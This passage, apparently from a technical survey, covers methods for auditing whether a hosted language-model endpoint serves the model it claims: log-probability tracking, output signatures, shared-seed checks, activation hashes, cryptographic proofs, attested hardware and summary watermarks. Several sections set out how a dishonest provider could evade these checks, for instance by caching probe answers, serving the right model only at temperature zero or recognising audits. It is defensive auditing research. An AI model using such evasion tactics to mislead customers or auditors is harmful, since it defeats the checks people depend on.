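*E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) presents methods for monitoring continuously while limiting false alarms. One version starts a new bet with a wealth of 1 every hour, keeps all the old bets running and adds up their wealth. If nothing has changed, the expected total after t hours is at most t. An alarm threshold of 8,760 therefore guarantees an average of at least 8,760 hours, or one year, before a false alarm. With separate hourly tests, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, the average is 20 hours.

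Methods that control this average, called the average run length, allow occasional false alarms in exchange for faster detection. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) notes that methods that limit the false-alarm rate often take longer to detect a change. A customer who can easily check an alarm may prefer the faster method, but one who would cancel a contract after a single alarm needs a limit on false alarms over the test's lifetime.

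An alarm does not always mean that the model has changed. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists changes in users, prompts and retrieved documents among the other possible causes. Richter and colleagues send the same prompts to a reference at the same time, so that a change in the customer's questions is not mistaken for a change in the model.

An auditor can also use repeated checks to certify an endpoint. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) describes change detectors built from confidence sequences, which are intervals that remain valid however often the auditor looks at them. The auditor can keep sampling until the interval lies inside the margin, then certify the endpoint for the sampling period only.

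### Three claims a pass might seem to support

Text outputs cannot establish that the endpoint runs the same weights as the claimed model. Reordering a neural network's internal units, together with their connections, gives a different list of weights that computes the same function. A distilled copy can also match the claimed model on every answer the auditor collects.

Passing a test does not show that the endpoint has the same output distribution as the claimed model on all inputs. No finite sample can prove that two distributions are exactly equal, and there are far more prompts than anyone can send. Llama 3's vocabulary allows about 10⁵¹ prompts of just ten tokens, and a substitute model could behave differently on only one of them.

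An equivalence test can support the conclusion that the endpoint behaves much like the claimed model on the tested prompts, within a stated margin and at a stated confidence level. If the auditor draws the prompts at random from the customer's own work, and the endpoint treats audit requests like any others, the conclusion extends to the average over that work. It does not extend to each prompt, because averaging can hide a large difference on a few of them.

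A customer who wants this kind of assurance has to choose the margin before seeing the results. Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original, and none stated a numerical margin in advance.

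## What stronger evidence exists when text is not enough?

Stronger evidence than text requires something extra from the provider, such as log-probabilities, a fixed random seed or a proof of the calculation. Checking several of these also requires the claimed model's weights, so it is much easier with open-weight models.

### Log-probability tracking

In 2025, Chauvin and colleagues developed log-probability tracking to detect when an endpoint changes. The auditor sends the letter "x" several times, asks for one output token, and records the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens. Later, the auditor does the same again. If a token is missing from one of the returned lists, the auditor assigns it the lowest log-probability in that list, because it can't have ranked any higher. The test statistic is

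S = (1/n) Σᵢ |aᵢ − bᵢ|,

where n is the number of different tokens, and aᵢ and bᵢ are the average log-probabilities of token i in the earlier and later samples. If three tokens average −0.50, −1.20 and −3.00 at first and −0.54, −1.15 and −2.91 later, S is 0.06. A permutation test then shows whether a difference of this size is unusual given the endpoint's normal fluctuations.

On the TinyChange benchmark, with ten samples per test, the method had a ROC AUC of 0.915, compared with 0.670 for Model Equality Testing. It reliably detected the removal of one weight in a thousand, while Model Equality Testing required the removal of about half the weights. All the methods detected LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights, poorly. In one small model, a single LoRA step changed the weights about 1/3,000 as much as a step of ordinary fine-tuning.

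Chauvin and colleagues also monitored 189 commercial endpoints hourly for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. They asked four of the providers about earlier suspected changes. Two did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details. The method cannot distinguish a new model from new hardware or software. In one case, the returned tokens changed but their probabilities did not, which suggests a harmless change to the tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens.

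A provider can block the method by withholding log-probabilities, or evade it by storing the model's answer to the prompt "x" and returning that answer after changing the model. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens for GPT-4.1 requests through OpenRouter, though not on its own API. Border inputs don't need log-probabilities and are nearly as accurate.

### Elliptical signatures

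Log-probabilities can also show which model produced an output. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025), in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, use a geometric property of the last layers of nearly all current language models. Just before a model computes its token scores, it rescales an internal vector of d numbers to a fixed length, so all possible vectors lie on a sphere. The final layer then stretches and rotates this sphere into an ellipse:

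z = W(γ ⊙ x + β),

where z is the list of token scores, x is the rescaled vector with length 1, W is the final layer's matrix, γ and β are a learned scaling and shift, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors element by element. To check an output, the auditor reverses these steps and sees whether the resulting vector has length 1.

Suppose d is 2, and the final layer multiplies the first number by 3 and leaves the second unchanged. Every output then satisfies (z₁/3)² + z₂² = 1. The output (2.4, 0.6) passes, because 0.64 + 0.36 = 1. The output (2.4, 0.8) gives 1.28, so it can't have come from this model.

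The auditor needs W, γ and β, but not the prompt or the rest of the weights. One output position is enough if the API reveals the log-probabilities of at least d tokens. Finlayson and colleagues tested outputs from four open-weight models and found that each output was several orders of magnitude closer to its own model's ellipse than to any other model's. The check also distinguished Olmo 2 from a version saved slightly earlier in its training.

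Someone without the weights would have to work out the ellipse from the model's outputs. An ellipse in d dimensions has d(d + 3)/2 unknown coefficients, so this takes about 8.4 million outputs for Llama 3 8B, where d is 4,096. Finlayson and colleagues estimate that the API requests would cost about $150,000 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and more than $16 million for a 70-billion-parameter model at GPT-4 Turbo prices. The time to fit the ellipse grows as d⁶. Extrapolating from small examples, they estimate that fitting it would take thousands of years for a typical 70-billion-parameter model, but they have not proved that there is no faster method.

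This protection fails if the provider has the final layer. Anyone can download that layer for an open-weight model and use it to adjust a substitute's outputs to fit the ellipse. The developer of a closed model can make the same adjustment. The check also misses changes to earlier layers if the last ones stay the same. A dishonest provider could also save genuine log-probabilities and combine them to support a false text. The signature is therefore most useful against a reseller of a closed model. The developer could give the ellipse to a trusted third party to check the reseller's outputs, but the reseller would have to return far more log-probabilities than most APIs do.

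*Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* (Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues, 2026) describes a signature that requires only the order of the tokens, not their probabilities. A model's final layer can produce only a tiny share of all possible orders. The paper proves that finding another final-layer matrix to fit a given set of orders is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm can do it efficiently in every case. However, in one test, distinguishing Olmo 3 8B from its instruction-tuned version took a ranking of about 2,500 tokens. For both signatures, it is not known whether someone could forge individual outputs without recovering the matrix.

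### Shared random seeds

Random sampling hides much of the difference between two models in ordinary text. If the claimed model answers "yes" 60% of the time and "no" 40% of the time, neither answer is suspicious. Token-DiFR, a method described in *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), removes most of this uncertainty by having the auditor and the provider use the same random seed, a number that determines every random draw.

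Many serving programs, including vLLM, choose a token by adding random noise to every score and taking the highest total:

chosen token = the token i with the largest zᵢ + T·gᵢ,

where T is the temperature and gᵢ is noise from a Gumbel distribution, a shape that makes this procedure equivalent to sampling from the softmax. The seed fixes every gᵢ. The auditor runs the claimed model on the prompt and the returned text, adds the same noise, and sees which token the claimed model would have chosen at each position.

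For example, suppose the claimed model scores "yes" at 2.0 and "no" at 1.6, which gives probabilities of about 60% and 40% at a temperature of 1. If the seed adds 0.1 to "yes" and 0.8 to "no", the totals are 2.1 and 2.4, so the claimed model must answer "no". A substitute with scores of 2.3 and 1.5 would answer "yes", because its totals are 2.4 and 2.3. The auditor records a gap of 0.3 between the claimed model's totals for the two tokens. Rounding errors at an honest provider change the answer only when the totals are almost tied, and more than 98% of tokens matched exactly in the honest tests.

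A slightly altered model also usually chooses the same token, often at more than 95% of positions, so the auditor averages the gaps over many tokens. The table shows the ROC AUC for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models Karvonen and colleagues tested. The 8-bit cache stores the model's intermediate results for earlier tokens at lower precision.

| Output tokens | 4-bit weights | 8-bit cache | Temperature 1.1 instead of 1 |
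|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.978 | 0.832 | 0.528 |
| 300 | 0.999 | 0.922 | 0.556 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 0.979 | 0.624 |
| 10,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.769 |

The tokens can come from many answers, so ten answers of 30 tokens each might be enough to detect the 4-bit copy. Even with a shared seed, auditors have to decide which differences an honest provider could produce. Running the same Qwen weights in Hugging Face's library made the outputs diverge so much that Karvonen and colleagues left those runs out of their main honest baseline.

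Token-DiFR adds no overhead for the provider, but the provider has to accept a seed with each request and disclose how it samples. The auditor needs the weights and enough hardware to run them. Checking is often three to five times as fast as generating, because the model can process a finished text all at once. Karvonen and colleagues did not test the method on speculative decoding, a common technique in which a small model drafts tokens for the large one to accept or reject.

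At temperature zero there is no random noise, so the auditor doesn't need a seed. Karvonen and colleagues used this to check five providers of Llama 3.1 8B, with about 500,000 output tokens from each. Groq's answers were close to those of the 16-bit model, and SiliconFlow's resembled those of the 8-bit copy it advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra diverged more. Cerebras and DeepInfra used an older chat template, which probably explains much of the difference. But a dishonest provider could pass this check by serving the right model only at temperature zero.

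### Activation hashes

A provider can also send evidence from the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to its token scores. In *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), the provider encodes the positions and values of the 128 largest activations in the last hidden layer as a polynomial, which takes only 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. The auditor runs the claimed model on the same text and compares its activations with the encoded ones. Rounding affects large activations least, so the comparison works across different chips and software.

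Ong and colleagues used TOPLOC to detect every change of model, prompt or precision that they tried, with no false alarms. Karvonen and colleagues found that its fixed thresholds failed to detect smaller changes such as quantization. The thresholds seem to be the problem rather than the hashes, because a classifier trained on TOPLOC's data detected 4-bit copies of a model from a few tokens. Karvonen and colleagues' own version, Activation-DiFR, compresses the activations with a random projection. It detected 4-bit copies with a ROC AUC above 0.999 from two tokens, and needed 25% to 75% less data than TOPLOC for the same accuracy.

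Activation hashes do not show how the provider generated the text. A provider could generate an answer with a cheap model, then run the claimed model over it once and send valid hashes. Karvonen and colleagues argue that this would cancel the savings, since the claimed model still has to run. But processing a finished text is much faster than generating one, so a provider with a very cheap substitute might still save money.

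### Cryptographic proofs

A cryptographic proof lets the customer check which model produced an answer without having the weights or the hardware to run them. The provider publishes a commitment, a short code that ties it to one set of weights without listing them. For each answer, the provider then produces a proof, which anyone can check, that the committed weights generated that text.

Cryptographic proofs of inference used to take far too long for everyday use. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that an earlier system, zkLLM, took 388 seconds to prove one run of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. The paper's method commits to the whole calculation in 5.8 milliseconds and reveals only the values along a path through the network. Checking takes about 12 milliseconds, but a single check could miss an error outside that path.

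*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proves the full calculation of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on a 4,096-token sequence in 92.5 seconds. This costs 6.4 cents at public GPU prices, or about $16 per million tokens. Generating the proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the tokens, and the proof is about 135 megabytes. A customer could reduce the cost by requesting proofs for only a few randomly chosen answers, as long as the provider must commit to each answer before learning which ones it has to prove.

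Sable also requires the provider to run a version of the model that uses only whole numbers. This version's top token matches the ordinary 16-bit model's at 86.3% of positions. A valid proof therefore applies to this altered version, which the customer has to accept as the claimed model. The proofs also leak information about the weights, and about 20,000 of them would expose a closed model.

Anthropic's FlashProve produces proofs while keeping the model's weights secret. On one H100 chip, it processes about 111 tokens per second for a 400-billion-parameter Llama 4 model, in windows of 1,024 tokens. By default, each proof checks only one token, the model's top choice after the window, and FlashProve does not check random sampling.

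### Attested hardware

Trusted execution environments are much cheaper than cryptographic proofs, but the customer has to trust the chip's manufacturer. Cai and colleagues built an endpoint that works as follows:

1. The processor starts a protected virtual machine and records a hash, or digital fingerprint, of the software that it loads. The provider can't read or alter the machine's memory.
2. A protected link extends this security to the graphics chip.
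3. The program inside the machine creates its own encryption key, so that customers can connect to it directly.
4. The program checks the hash of the model's weights before serving them.
5. The hardware signs a report of the software's fingerprint, which the customer can verify.

With Llama 3 8B on one H100 chip, this protection reduced output by 15% when the server handled one request at a time, but by only 3% with 64 at once. The first token took 9% to 16% longer to arrive.

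Attestation requires the provider to have suitable chips and publish its serving software for inspection, although the weights can stay private. It covers only requests that reach the protected machine, so a customer who connects through a reseller has to verify the machine's key directly. Otherwise, the reseller could show a genuine report but send answers from somewhere else.

### How strong is the case against software-only checks?

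Cai and colleagues conclude that software-only methods are "fundamentally unreliable". They argue that text tests need many queries and miss subtle substitutions, and that checks based on log-probabilities fail because of normal fluctuations. They recommend attested hardware. They also want providers to disclose exact model versions and quantization, return log-probabilities consistently, and agree on standard ways to verify answers.

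Later research weakens the argument about cost and sensitivity. Log-probability tracking averages out much of the fluctuation. Border inputs and the factual questions used by Fang and colleagues are cheap, sensitive tests that need only text. None of these methods requires special hardware.

However, none of these tests catches every kind of substitute, and a provider that recognises an audit can evade them all. Cai and colleagues are therefore right to call such tests "fundamentally unreliable" against a provider determined to cheat with a close substitute, but the phrase is too strong when a provider makes an ordinary swap and does not try to hide it from auditors.

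### Reasoning summaries

Some services hide a model's reasoning and show the customer only a short summary. In *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) watermark these summaries with a system called SUMMARK. Before the service starts, a trusted auditor assigns each model a secret set of tokens, about 30% of the vocabulary, and trains a small add-on that makes the model use them more often in its summaries. The auditor later counts these tokens and checks whether the count is normal for the claimed model.

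With a 1% false-alarm rate, the test detected substitutions between models of different sizes or families 97.5% of the time on general questions and at least 99.9% of the time on mathematics and programming. The models had between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, far fewer than leading commercial models have. The test also flagged 8-bit copies of three of the four models more than 90% of the time, but it flagged copies of the smallest model between 4% and 45% of the time.

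The provider must let the auditor prepare each model in advance, must use the add-on for every summary, and must not be able to extract it. A provider could reduce average detection on mathematics to 79% by translating the summaries into another language and back. In the worst case, a substitute trained on watermarked summaries passed the test 63% of the time. If a separate process writes the summary, the watermark doesn't show which model wrote the answer, so a provider could use the claimed model for the summary and a cheaper one for the answer.

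### Which evidence suits open and closed models?

The table compares what each method requires.

| Evidence | What the provider supplies | Weights the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | log-probabilities of a few tokens | none |
| Elliptical signature | log-probabilities of thousands of tokens | final layer |
| Token-DiFR | seed and sampling method, or nothing at temperature zero | all |
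| TOPLOC | activation hashes | all |
| Cryptographic proof | commitment to the weights and a proof | none |
| Attested hardware | signed report and public serving software | none |
| Reasoning summaries | watermarked summaries | access during setup |

For an open-weight model, Token-DiFR at temperature zero is a good first test because it does not need the provider's cooperation. If the provider accepts seeds, the auditor can also check ordinary requests at other temperatures. Activation hashes are worth adding to detect small changes from very short answers. A customer who cannot run the model needs attested hardware or a cryptographic proof, and can compare the weight hash or commitment with one computed from the published weights.

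For a closed model, the right evidence depends on whom the customer suspects. If it is a reseller, the customer can compare the reseller's answers with those from the official API, or ask the developer to support checks of the elliptical signature. If it is the developer, the customer has no independent reference, so log-probability tracking and border inputs can only detect changes.

Attested hardware, or a proof that doesn't reveal the weights, can show that a closed model's weights still match a particular hash or commitment. This is most useful if an outside evaluator recorded the same hash or commitment when testing the model, because customers can then confirm that they are getting the weights the evaluator tested. Without such a record, customers know only that the weights haven't changed, and have to trust the developer about which model the weights belong to.
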